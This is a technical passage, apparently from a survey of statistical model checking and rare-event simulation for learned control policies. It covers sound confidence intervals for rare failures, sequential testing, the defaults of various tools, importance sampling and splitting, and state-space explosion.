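The number of runs needed depends heavily on what the analyst wants to establish. The last two columns of the table compare a fast simulator with one that takes ten seconds per run, which is plausible for an agent that calls a large language model. Both columns are for runs done one after another, although in practice runs can be spread over many machines.

| Aim | Runs | At a million runs per second | At ten seconds per run |
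|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ from a clean record, 95% confidence | 16 million | 16 seconds | 5 years |
| Estimate with a 10% relative standard error | 540 million | 9 minutes | 170 years |
| Okamoto interval with an absolute error of 10⁻⁷, 95% confidence | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6 years | 58 million years |

The first row gives the minimum number of runs, 16 million, that could produce a bound as low as the true value. The bound is that low only if no run fails, but the ladder fails three times on average in that many runs and has no failures only 5% of the time. In the second row, the analyst sees about 100 failures. With exactly 100, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is precise enough to answer most questions about the ladder.

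The tool in the third row sets the number of runs for the worst case, a policy that fails half the time. Switching to Clopper-Pearson while keeping that assumption would only halve the number. A two-step method avoids the assumption and is still sound. The analyst first uses part of the permitted error probability to get a rough interval for p, then uses the rest to calculate how many further runs are enough for the least favourable value in that interval.

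For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a clean record has to be three billion runs long. Rare-event simulation exists to reduce that number.

### Coverage, and why normal intervals fail near zero

The coverage of a method is the fraction of repeated analyses whose interval contains the true value. For a given p and n, it equals the sum of the probabilities of all failure counts from 0 to n whose intervals contain p, so it can be calculated without repeating the analyses. A sound method has at least the stated coverage for every p.

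The textbook interval, often called the normal or Wald interval, fails this test. With p̂ = k/n for the observed share of failures, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

at 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many runs approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when the expected number of failures is small, however large n is. With no failures, p̂ is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

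A million runs of the ladder produce no failures 83% of the time, and the interval then contains only 0, so it misses the true probability of 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. Its coverage is therefore 17% instead of the stated 95%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has 98.5% coverage here. Its coverage usually exceeds the stated confidence because the number of failures is a whole number, so the error probability can't be set to exactly 5%.

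Chen and colleagues warned control engineers in 2003 that the coverage of normal intervals can fall far below the stated level for rare events, even with very large samples. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals are among the better-known replacements, but Meggendorfer and colleagues list them as methods that reach the stated coverage only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. That average is little evidence of the coverage for a policy whose failure probability is known to be extremely low.

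Meggendorfer and two colleagues counted the Wilson interval with an added correction among the valid methods. A later survey by Budde and colleagues, which all three also worked on, classes it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

### Stopping when the interval looks good

A sound interval can lose its guarantee if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the true failure probability is exactly one in a million, and a tester wants to show that it is lower. The tester simulates three million runs and accepts the system if none fails. If there is a failure, the tester continues to 4.7 million runs and accepts the system if there was only one failure in total. Each rule has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the system when used alone, but the two together have a 7.6% chance. Adding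 the rules from the next two rows of the earlier table raises this to 10.8%.

In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show that if an analyst keeps recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every run, it will eventually exclude the true value with probability 1. This happens because the observed share of failures keeps fluctuating around p and occasionally deviates from it by more than any margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers found that six of seven earlier papers on MDPs with unknown transition probabilities had made the mistake of relying on such intervals, which invalidated their proofs of correctness.

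One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the planned checks. If the first check gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the total cannot exceed 5%. The first check then needs 3.7 million runs without an unsafe state, instead of 3.0 million, to support a bound of one in a million.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows a check after every run. It decides between two values of p instead of estimating p. Suppose that the analyst regards 5 × 10⁻⁷ as good enough and 10⁻⁶ as unacceptable. The test keeps track of the ratio

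Λ = (probability of the results so far if p = 5 × 10⁻⁷) / (probability of the same results if p = 10⁻⁶).

Λ starts at 1. Each clean run raises it by about one part in two million, and each failure halves it. The analyst accepts the system when Λ reaches 20 and rejects it when Λ falls to 1/20.

If p is 10⁻⁶, Λ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game: its expected value after the next run is its current value. Money that starts at 1 and can't become negative reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, or else its average would exceed 1. The chance of wrongly accepting the system is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks Λ. The same argument applied to 1/Λ bounds the chance of wrongly rejecting it. If p lies between the two values being tested, in what is called the indifference region, the test may give either answer, so it is suitable only when both answers are acceptable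 there.

This test accepts after 6.0 million runs if there are no failures, and each failure adds 1.4 million to the number of runs required. The ladder takes about 8.1 million runs on average and almost never fails the test.

Kueffner and colleagues use a similar ratio for every possible value of p. This produces a confidence sequence, which is an interval after each run with a stated confidence that all the intervals contain the true value. They replace Wald's fixed alternative with a prediction that adapts to the results. One version gives the first run a failure probability of 1/2 and, if no run fails, the second 1/4, the third 1/6 and so on. They exclude a value of p from the interval once the observed results are 20 times as likely under this prediction as under that value.

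After a million clean runs, the probability that the prediction assigned to that record is about 1 in 1,770, and all candidate probabilities above 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ are ruled out. This bound is 3.5 times as high as the one from a sample size fixed in advance because it remains valid whenever the analyst stops.

### What existing tools do by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, using published descriptions and, for several tools, a current version or its documentation. Eight tools can bound a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of those use a sound method. Three of the five use the Okamoto bound, which takes more runs than necessary. Ten tools can keep sampling until they reach a requested precision, but only two of those use a sound method, in both cases the Okamoto bound.

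UPPAAL SMC is sound in the mode where the user fixes the number of runs, because it uses the Clopper-Pearson interval. In the mode where the user asks for a certain precision, it is unsound because it makes the mistake described above, recalculating that interval as runs come in and stopping once it is narrow enough. PRISM used a close relative of the normal interval in both modes. Two tools relied on a method by Chen whose coverage did not fall short in tests, but nobody has proved that the method is sound.

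To see whether this matters on realistic models, Budde and colleagues analyzed each of 44 benchmark problems 5,000 times at a nominal 95% confidence. The analyses estimated an expected reward, such as the average number of messages a protocol sends, rather than a probability. With 1,000 simulated runs per analysis, the normal interval's coverage was significantly below 95% on 10 problems. When each analysis instead stopped once the normal interval was narrow enough, coverage fell short on 16 problems and was 72% on the worst.

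The survey describes the tools' defaults at the time of writing, and some tools let users select other methods. One tool, modes, was developed by the same researchers and has been changed to use Clopper-Pearson by default. The default matters a great deal when failures are rare, because an unsound tool is most likely to report a reassuring zero when the simulation runs contain no failures.

### Testing neural policies on a racetrack

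Deep statistical model checking applies the method to neural networks, treating them as black boxes (project page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*). The test case is Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game in which a car must get from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network can change the car's speed by one unit along each axis. The road is slippery, so the change fails with probability 0.2.

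The researchers trained networks by reinforcement learning and simulated runs from every cell of the map, aiming for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Their heat maps show that the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three tracks, but above 0.5 in sizeable areas of the other two.

The maps showed faults that were not visible in the training score. On one track, the score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, and the car became more likely to reach the goal overall, but in an area near the start its chance of reaching the goal dropped below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper one. The same group later ran such checks at regular intervals during training and focused further training on the weak areas, which made the policies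 more robust.

The Racetrack experiments also directly test the claim that the number of states doesn't matter. The researchers divided the same track into finer and finer cells, until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, because a car needs more steps to cross a finer grid. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the policy. Poor networks crashed almost every time and good ones almost never did, so both were quick to assess, while mediocre networks took longest.

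An error of 0.01 is small enough for finding a corner where the car crashes half the time, but too large for distinguishing the ladder from a policy that fails once in 200 runs.

### Two tools for policies without a formal model

In the Racetrack studies, the tool generated runs from a formal model of the game. Most reinforcement learning environments, however, are ordinary programs that follow a common interface called Gymnasium. PyDSMC, a Python package from 2025, works with any of them. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues first used the package to check how well training curves reflect a policy's performance. A training curve plots the rewards a policy collects while it is learning and trying out random actions. They repeatedly paused training, ran the current policy without learning or exploration, and compared the resulting curve with the training curve. The two curves mostly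 lay outside each other's 95% confidence intervals. They also peaked at different times, so a developer who picked the policy at the peak of the training curve would have picked one well below the best.

PyDSMC chooses a statistical method based on the type of question, and users can require a sound one. By default, it uses the normal interval for probabilities. Gros and colleagues justify this default on the grounds that the interval is widely used and needs fewer runs. In their experiments, Clopper-Pearson needed about twice as many.

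One of the eight example environments, a grid world with moving obstacles, shows the drawback. PyDSMC reported a collision probability of 0.0 after 1,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 0.0. A zero-width interval meets any precision requirement, so it did not trigger further sampling. With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the correct two-sided 95% interval extends to 0.37%. The difference was harmless here because the evaluation was meant to explain why the agent reached its goal in only 49% of runs, and even a 0.37% collision rate could not explain that. In a safety case, the same output would be a claim that collisions are impossible.

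GS and colleagues use one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds throughout. They trained policies with four learning algorithms in each of three simulated robot environments and ran every policy 10,000 times per setting. A run counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Both conditions are necessary, because a policy that ended every run immediately would never do anything unsafe, and one policy failed at its task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%.

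A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%. Only two of the twelve policies passed. One of the rejected policies failed in 4.6% of runs, but its upper bound was 5.1%.

The policy with the best safety record had no violations in 10,000 runs, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.0004 on its probability of a violation. The simple formula 3/n would give 0.0003. The paper's bound is higher because GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold together with 90% confidence. Each bound could therefore be wrong with probability at most 0.1/9, which gives a bound of ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045.

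The noise settings mattered far more than this correction. The other policy that passed failed in 2.9% of runs without noise and in 68% with the strongest random noise on both its observations and its actions.

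## Simulating rare failures: importance sampling and splitting

Rare-event simulation can estimate the ladder's failure probability to within about 10% from 13 runs, whereas ordinary simulation needs 540 million. It still works with a black-box policy, but someone has to know or find out roughly how failures happen.

The two main techniques are importance sampling and importance splitting. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures become common, then weights each failing run to undo the change. Importance splitting keeps the probabilities the same and restarts copies of the runs that have come closest to failure. Both go back to nuclear physics. In *Fast Simulation of Rare Events in Queueing and Reliability Models*, Heidelberger traces importance sampling to calculations by von Neumann, Ulam, Fermi and others in the 1940s. In *Importance Splitting for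 Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2013) say splitting was perhaps first applied to the passage of neutrons through a shield.

### Reweighting the runs

Let P(ω) be the probability of a run ω in the original simulator, and let F(ω) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability p is the sum of P(ω) · F(ω) over all runs. Now choose another distribution Q, called the proposal, and multiply and divide by it:

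p = Σ P(ω) · F(ω) = Σ Q(ω) · W(ω) · F(ω), where W(ω) = P(ω)/Q(ω).

The last sum is the average of W · F over runs drawn from Q. So the analyst draws n runs from the proposal and computes

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ W(ωᵢ) · F(ωᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals p, as long as Q gives a positive probability to every failing run that has a positive probability under P. If Q rules out some way of failing, the estimate leaves out that part of the risk.

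For a Markov chain, W is the product of one ratio per step, the original probability of the step divided by its probability under the proposal. The analyst often doesn't need to know most of these probabilities. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, change only the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian. The policy's response to a disturbance has the same probability under P and Q, so it cancels out of the ratio. What remains is

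W = Π (over all steps t) d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ),

where d is the original distribution of the disturbance x in state s, and q is the changed one. The policy can stay sealed, but the analyst must be able to write down d and control the disturbances in the simulator.

### The ladder with its probabilities swapped

Suppose the proposal swaps the ladder's two probabilities, so that a run moves up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Each step up then contributes a factor of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 to the weight, and each step down contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9. A run from level 1 to level 8 always has seven more steps up than down, so every failing run has the same weight, 9⁻⁷, or about 2.09 × 10⁻⁷.

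Under this proposal, 8/9 of the runs fail. Multiplying this fraction by 9⁻⁷ gives 8/9 × 9⁻⁷ ≈ 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, the same value as the equations in the model-checking section. The simulation only has to estimate the fraction 8/9, which is easy.

Runs under the swapped probabilities are longer, averaging 7.6 steps instead of 1.25, but this sixfold increase is tiny compared with the 43-million-fold reduction in the number of runs.

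Because all the weights are equal, the analyst can also get a sound confidence interval by counting failures. If 89 of 100 runs fail, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the proposal's failure probability is 0.812 to 0.944. Multiplying both ends by 9⁻⁷ gives 1.70 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.97 × 10⁻⁷ for the ladder. Even without any runs, p can't exceed 9⁻⁷, the same upper bound as in the hand-checked certificate, because the proposal's failure probability is at most 1.

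When weights differ between runs, as they usually do, counting failures isn't enough. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adapts an empirical Bernstein bound to weighted outcomes. Such bounds combine the observed variance with the largest value a single outcome could take, and they hold for a finite number of runs. Most other work reports only a standard error or an approximate interval.

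### Two sources of error

How good a proposal is depends on how often it fails and on how much the weights of its failing runs differ. Let a be the proposal's failure probability and m the average weight of its failing runs, so that p = a · m. Let c² be the variance of those weights divided by m². The average of (W · F)² is then a · m² · (1 + c²). Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of a single run:

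relative variance = (1 − a)/a + c²/a.

The term (1 − a)/a is large when runs under the proposal seldom fail, and c²/a is large when the weights of the failing runs are uneven. With n runs, the relative standard error is √(relative variance/n). In ordinary simulation, all weights are 1 and a equals p, so the relative variance is (1 − p)/p.

The table applies the formula to four proposals for the ladder, which differ only in the probability of moving up.

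| Probability of moving up | Runs that fail | (1 − a)/a | c²/a | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary simulation) | 1 in 5.4 million | 5.4 million | 0 | 540 million |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 7 | 37 | 4,400 |
| 0.9 (swapped) | 88.9% | 0.125 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 0.01 | infinite | unattainable |

Sampling with a fair coin already works much better than ordinary simulation. Most of the remaining error comes from uneven weights. A run that climbs straight to level 8 has weight 1.28 × 10⁻⁵, and each detour of one step down and one step up multiplies the weight by 0.36.

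With an upward probability of 0.99, almost every run fails, but the variance is infinite. Each detour now multiplies the weight by about 9. Runs with many detours are very rare under this proposal, but as the number of detours increases, the squared weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Heidelberger warns that a carelessly chosen proposal can produce arbitrarily bad results. A high failure rate in the simulation is therefore poor evidence that the proposal is good, and a proposal like this one can also make an estimate look far more certain than it is.

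### The perfect proposal

Blanchet and Lam (2011), in *Rare Event Simulation Techniques*, show that the estimator has zero variance when the proposal is the original distribution restricted to the runs that fail, Q*(ω) = P(ω) · F(ω)/p. Every run drawn from Q* fails and has weight P/Q* = p, so a single run gives p exactly.

On the ladder, the perfect proposal moves up from level i with probability 0.1 · h(i+1)/h(i), where h is the failure probability from each level. This probability is 1 at level 1, 0.91 at level 2, 0.901 at level 3, and close to 0.9 from there on. The swapped probabilities are so effective because they are close to the perfect ones except at level 1, where a swapped run has a 10% chance of stepping down and ending safely.

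Nobody can use the perfect proposal directly, because it requires the probabilities that the simulation is meant to find. But an approximation can be good enough that the number of runs needed does not depend on how rare the failure is. Heidelberger calls this property bounded relative error. In his example, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% with 99% confidence takes 6.64 × 10¹¹ runs of ordinary simulation. If the standard deviation of a single weighted outcome is never more than ten times the failure probability p, importance sampling needs at most 66,400 runs for the same accuracy, whatever the value of p.

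The swapped ladder has this property. With the unsafe state at level 20, the weight falls to 9⁻¹⁹, but 8/9 of the runs still fail and 13 runs are still enough.

### Finding a proposal

For systems that fail through many small steps in a bad direction, there is a standard recipe called exponential tilting. It multiplies the probability of each step x by e^(θx) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

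Q(x) = e^(θx − ψ(θ)) · P(x), where ψ(θ) is the logarithm of the average of e^(θx) under P.

A ladder run that fails after k steps has climbed seven levels in total, so its weight is e^(−7θ + kψ(θ)). The weight depends on the length of the run unless ψ(θ) is 0. Setting it to 0 means solving

0.1 · e^θ + 0.9 · e^(−θ) = 1,

which gives e^θ = 9 (or 1, which changes nothing). The new probability of moving up is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so tilting leads to the swapped ladder without any guesswork. Analysts of waiting lines make the same move when they want a queue to overflow: they exchange the arrival rate and the service rate.

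For inputs with a normal distribution, tilting shifts the mean. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 5, an event with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Shifting the mean to 5 makes half of the runs fail, and about 570 runs give a relative standard error of 10%.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this to the probability that a neural network's output exceeds a high threshold when its input is normally distributed. The algorithm searches for the most likely input that causes a failure and shifts the mean there. One shift is enough only if all failing inputs lie on the far side of a flat boundary through that point. Otherwise, the algorithm excludes the region already covered, searches for the most likely failure in the rest, and repeats. The final proposal is a mixture of the shifted distributions.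 The paper proves that its efficiency is close to the best possible as the threshold rises, which is unusual for neural networks. However, the search requires the network's weights, so the method cannot treat the network as a black box.

When no such analysis is available, the cross-entropy method learns a proposal from simulated runs. The analyst picks a family of proposals, such as all ladders with the same probability u of moving up at every level. The method then looks for the member that gives the highest average log-probability to the failing runs, each counted with its weight. For the ladder the solution is a simple fraction, summed over failing runs:

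u = Σ W · (steps up) / Σ W · (all steps).

Delecki and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, in which finding a proposal that produces failures requires failures to learn from. A common way around it is to start with an easier target. Of 10,000 ordinary ladder runs, about 110 reach level 3, and around 95.5% of the steps in those runs are upward. When u is set to 0.955, about 95% of runs reach level 8. Applying the formula to these runs, with their weights, lowers u to about 0.915, which is the best value by the cross-entropy criterion and gives practically the same variance as 0.9. Two rounds of learning therefore find a good u without the mathematics of tilting.

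Real systems have far more than one number to learn, and the updates can concentrate on the failures that earlier rounds happened to find and miss others. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), an existing method missed one of three failure regions. Defensive mixing is a partial safeguard. It draws a fixed share λ of the runs from the original distribution P and the rest from the learned proposal. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it in a cross-entropy search for the errors of language models. The resulting mixture Q is at least λ · P everywhere, so the weight P/Q can never exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. This rules out infinite variance, but it guarantees only that the number of runs won't be much more than ten times what ordinary simulation needs.

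### Importance splitting

Importance sampling requires the probability of each changed step under both the original and the modified distribution. Each run is weighted by the product of the ratios of these probabilities, and multiplying thousands of ratios can cause numerical problems. Jegourel and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using splitting, which doesn't need these weights. Splitting only requires a simulator that can save its state and resume from it with fresh random numbers.

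The idea is to write a rare event as a chain of less rare ones. To reach level 8, a ladder run must first reach level 2, then level 3, and so on. So

p = P(reach 2 from 1) · P(reach 3 from 2) · … · P(reach 8 from 7),

where each factor is the probability of reaching the next level before level 0.

Fixed-effort splitting works through the levels one at a time. The analyst starts 1,000 runs at level 1 and stops each one when it reaches level 2 or ends safely. About 100 reach level 2. The analyst saves their states, starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, and counts how many reach level 3. After seven such stages, the analyst multiplies together the share of runs that reached the next level in each stage to get the estimate.

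The true shares are 0.1 for the first stage, 0.1099 for the next, 0.1110 for the one after that, and practically 1/9 for the remaining four. Their product is 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. The relative variances of the stages add up approximately:

Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(1,000 · pᵢ) ≈ 57/1,000,

and the square root of this is a relative standard error of about 24%. The whole estimate takes 7,000 short runs. With 7,000 ordinary runs, the relative standard error would be about 2,800%.

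Reducing the error to 10% with splitting takes about 40,000 runs, which is about 13,000 times fewer than ordinary simulation requires but 3,000 times more than the swapped ladder. Splitting is less efficient than a nearly perfect proposal, but it only requires the analyst to know that higher levels of the ladder are closer to failure.

The calculation also slightly favors splitting, because every run that reaches a given level of the ladder is in the same state. In a larger model, the runs arrive in different states, and many of the restarted runs may descend from the same few earlier runs. Their outcomes are then correlated, so the error is larger than the formula gives.

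Another version of splitting, RESTART, handles all the levels in one simulation. Suppose each run that rises to a new level, from level 2 to level 7, splits into ten copies. A copy ends if it falls back below the level at which it was created, except for one copy that continues as the original run. Because there are six splits, each run that reaches level 8 counts as one millionth of a failure. Each starting run produces 0.186 such arrivals on average, which again gives a failure probability of 1.86 × 10⁻⁷.

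### Where to put the levels

Splitting works poorly with too few levels or too many. If the analyst split the same 7,000 ladder runs between two stages, from level 1 to level 4 and from there to level 8, the final stage would have a success probability of only 1.5 in 10,000. In nearly 60% of attempts, no run would reach level 8 and the estimate would be zero. With too many levels, the simulator spends its time saving and copying states. Jegourel and colleagues note that the relative variance is lowest when all stages have the same success probability. The ladder's levels happen to come close to this.

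Adaptive methods choose the levels during the simulation. They score each run by how close it came to failure, set the next level at the score that, say, the highest-scoring tenth of runs reached, and continue from that level.

Subset simulation applies this to systems whose random inputs the simulator draws in advance, such as all the gusts of wind during a drone's landing. It draws 1,000 sets of inputs, ranks them by how narrowly the drone avoids a crash, and keeps the worst 100. It then makes small random changes to these sets and discards any change that moves the landing out of the worst tenth. An acceptance rule ensures that the new sets still follow the original distribution within that region. After six rounds, the region has a probability of about one in a million, and multiplying this by the share of crashes within the region gives the estimate.

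Each new set resembles the one it came from, so the sets aren't independent. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) therefore combines subset simulation with importance sampling. Its algorithm draws fresh inputs from several proposal distributions at once, adjusts those distributions with the cross-entropy method as the threshold tightens, and reuses samples from all earlier stages in the final estimate.

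Splitting has also been applied to neural networks. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses it to test whether random corruption of an input changes a network's answer with a probability below some critical level. The test's guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, and it needs relatively few calls to the network, even when the network is large.

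### The importance function

All versions of splitting rely on a function, usually called an importance function, that ranks states by how close they are to failure. For neutrons in a shield it is the depth they have reached, and for the ladder it is the level. The ideal function would rank states by their failure probability, which nobody knows in advance. A poor function doesn't bias a properly constructed estimate, but it raises the variance because the simulator copies runs that aren't really closer to failure.

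For software, it is often unclear what "closer" means, because a requirement may be simply true or false. Jegourel and colleagues break such a requirement into a sequence of weaker ones, each of which implies the one before it. For example, if a failure requires three faults, the levels can be one, two and three faults. Where this leaves large gaps between levels, they add rules of thumb, such as giving a higher score to runs that have used less of their time limit.

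A program can also derive the function from a model. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) describe the general approach in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*. The program searches backwards from the unsafe states to find d(s), the smallest number of transitions from each state s to failure. The importance of s is the largest finite distance in the model minus d(s). On the ladder, level 8 is at distance 0 and level 1 is at distance 7, so the importance of each level from 1 to 8 is its number minus 1. Level 0 gets minus infinity because no path leads from it to failure.

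This count ignores how probable the transitions are, and the search needs a description of the model, which a sealed simulator doesn't provide. The count also ignores time, and some systems fail only when events coincide. In an example from Dengler and colleagues, a system with a backup power supply and the electricity grid fails only if the two break down in a particular order. The shortest route to failure requires the backup to break down twice, each time after little more than its minimum lifetime of 9.8 time units, while the grid lasts for almost its maximum of 20. Whether a run is close to failure therefore depends on the components' remaining lifetimes as well as on which ones are working.

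*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) had already included these timers in the backward search. For each combination of working and broken components, the search computes the sets of timer values from which failure is still possible and how many transitions it takes. But this version ranked a run by the lifetimes drawn when its timers started, so only runs that happened to draw the right combination of lifetimes ranked high.

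The 2026 version redraws the remaining lifetimes during the run, given how long each component has already lasted, and ranks the run by the best combination still possible. It also stops runs that can no longer fail before the time limit. These changes made the estimates substantially more accurate in tests on fault trees and a queueing network. But for timers with no upper or lower limit, redrawing makes the time-sensitive function identical to the ordinary one, so the extra work brings no benefit.

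### Results on controllers

Delecki and colleagues tested a learned proposal on four controllers. The proposal is a small neural network that reads the current state and returns a distribution for the next disturbance, so it can make large disturbances more likely when they could lead to failure. The algorithm replaces the sharp boundary between safe and failed runs with a smooth one that gives near misses some credit, so the network can learn before it finds any failures. It keeps a collection of runs, replaces them with newly simulated ones according to their weights, and trains the network on the collection.

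Each method had 50,000 runs per attempt, and the table shows the average size of the error over ten attempts, as a percentage of the failure probability.

| Controller | Failure probability | Steps per run | Ordinary simulation | Cross-entropy method | Learned proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
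| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method here used a proposal that ignored the state, and on the F-16 it did worse than ordinary simulation. The learned proposal exposed a specific weakness in that controller, a finding an engineer could use even without the estimate. The proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft would have started to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre until it was too late.

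The reference values come from ten million ordinary runs per controller, which produced only about 200 to 660 failures each. The values are therefore uncertain by 4% to 7%, so an error of 6% on the pendulum is about the smallest the comparison could detect. The comparison was possible only because the failures weren't extremely rare, since checking a probability of 10⁻⁹ this way would have taken far too many runs.

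He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied importance sampling to a neural policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on bumpy ground. Each bump or hollow has four properties (distance ahead, sideways offset, radius and height), and ten values of each give 10,000 possible terrain pieces. A separate network learned from earlier runs to score how dangerous each piece would be at the current moment. When the highest score exceeded a threshold, the proposal distribution weighted pieces in proportion to their scores, with a 1% share of uniformly random terrain so that no piece had probability zero. Otherwise, the proposal was normally uniform, like the original distribution.

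From 119,990 such runs, He and colleagues estimated that the policy fails with probability 3.58 × 10⁻⁴. They then trained a second policy on dangerous terrain and let it take over in risky situations, which lowered the estimate to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. The proposal distribution made the original policy fail at least 16 times as often as on ordinary terrain. It is less clear how much this improved the estimate, because the gain also depends on how uneven the weights were. The same number of ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures and a relative standard error of 15%, so importance sampling was helpful but not necessary at this failure rate.

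Runs are much harder to collect on a physical robot. He et al. had a robot arm try to put a banana on a plate 50 times per policy, with starting positions drawn from a similar proposal distribution. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3% to 6.6%). The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², was 12.4 for the 50 trials. It equals the number of trials when all the importance weights W are the same and shrinks as they become more uneven.

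## State-space explosion: how large a policy can be checked

A model with 12 variables that can each take 10 values has 10¹² states. Storing one 8-byte number per state takes 8 terabytes, hundreds of times the memory of an ordinary computer, and each additional 10-value variable multiplies the storage needed by ten. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion, and it is the main obstacle to computing failure probabilities without sampling.

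Twelve machines, each with nine possible levels of unrepaired faults, have 9¹², or about 282 billion, combinations of levels. If the machines don't affect each other, nobody needs to list these combinations. Each machine fails with probability 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, so at least one of them fails with probability 1 − (1 − 1.86 × 10⁻⁷)¹², or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. But if the machines share a repair crew, a fault in one delays repairs to the others. This calculation is then wrong, and the model checker has to handle all the combinations.

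### What fixing the policy saves

Leaving out the states that a policy never reaches can shrink the model, but not always by much. The platelet-ordering network described earlier reached one state in 323, whereas the sepsis policy reached every state in its model. The reduction is small when chance can push the system into almost any state, whatever the policy does. Even a 323-fold reduction is offset by adding two or three variables with ten values each.

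The network also has to choose an action in every state that remains. COOL-MC built the James Bond chain at about 80 states per second. At that rate, a billion states would take five months and 10¹² states about 400 years. Running the network on many states at once would be faster, but it wouldn't solve the memory problem.

### Smaller representations of the same chain

Model checkers usually store a chain as a sparse matrix, a list of the transitions with nonzero probability. A decision diagram stores the same information as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables, with the probabilities at the end. When different answers lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram stores those questions only once, so a small diagram can represent billions of states if the model is very regular.

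The diagram for the solution may be large even when the diagram for the model is small, because failure probabilities usually differ from state to state and leave few identical parts to merge. A neural network's choices may also follow no simple pattern in the variables, which can make the diagrams large.

Another approach is to merge equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels, such as "unsafe", and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. If the 12 machines are identical and the crew treats them all alike, only the number of machines at each level matters. Merging then reduces 282 billion states to 125,970. A trained network may break this symmetry by treating identical machines differently.

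Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, argue that equivalence is often too strict for realistic chains, because merged states must agree on every property a user might check. Their method preserves only the probability of the property being checked. It translates the property into an automaton, which reads the labels along a run and tracks what matters for the property. If two steps have the same effect on the automaton as one, the tool can replace them with a single step.

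On the ladder, this lets the tool remove level 2. A run that moves up from level 1 to level 2 next goes to level 3 with probability 0.1 or back to level 1 with probability 0.9. The tool can therefore replace the step from level 1 to level 2 with a direct step to level 3, with probability 0.01, and a step that stays at level 1, with probability 0.09. After the same change to the step down from level 3, no transition leads to level 2, and the shorter ladder still fails with probability 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. Because the replacement changes the number of steps, it would be wrong for a requirement with a step limit.

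Matsumoto and colleagues report that preparing chains in this way made the whole computation up to 18 times as fast as using Storm alone. The speedup was clearest for complex requirements, so it may be less clear for avoiding an unsafe state, which is one of the simplest requirements.

### Using graphics processors

Some chains are large because each state has many possible successors. If a chain has a million states and any state can follow any other, it has 10¹² transitions, so even a sparse matrix is enormous. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) presents Tessa, a tool for such dense chains.

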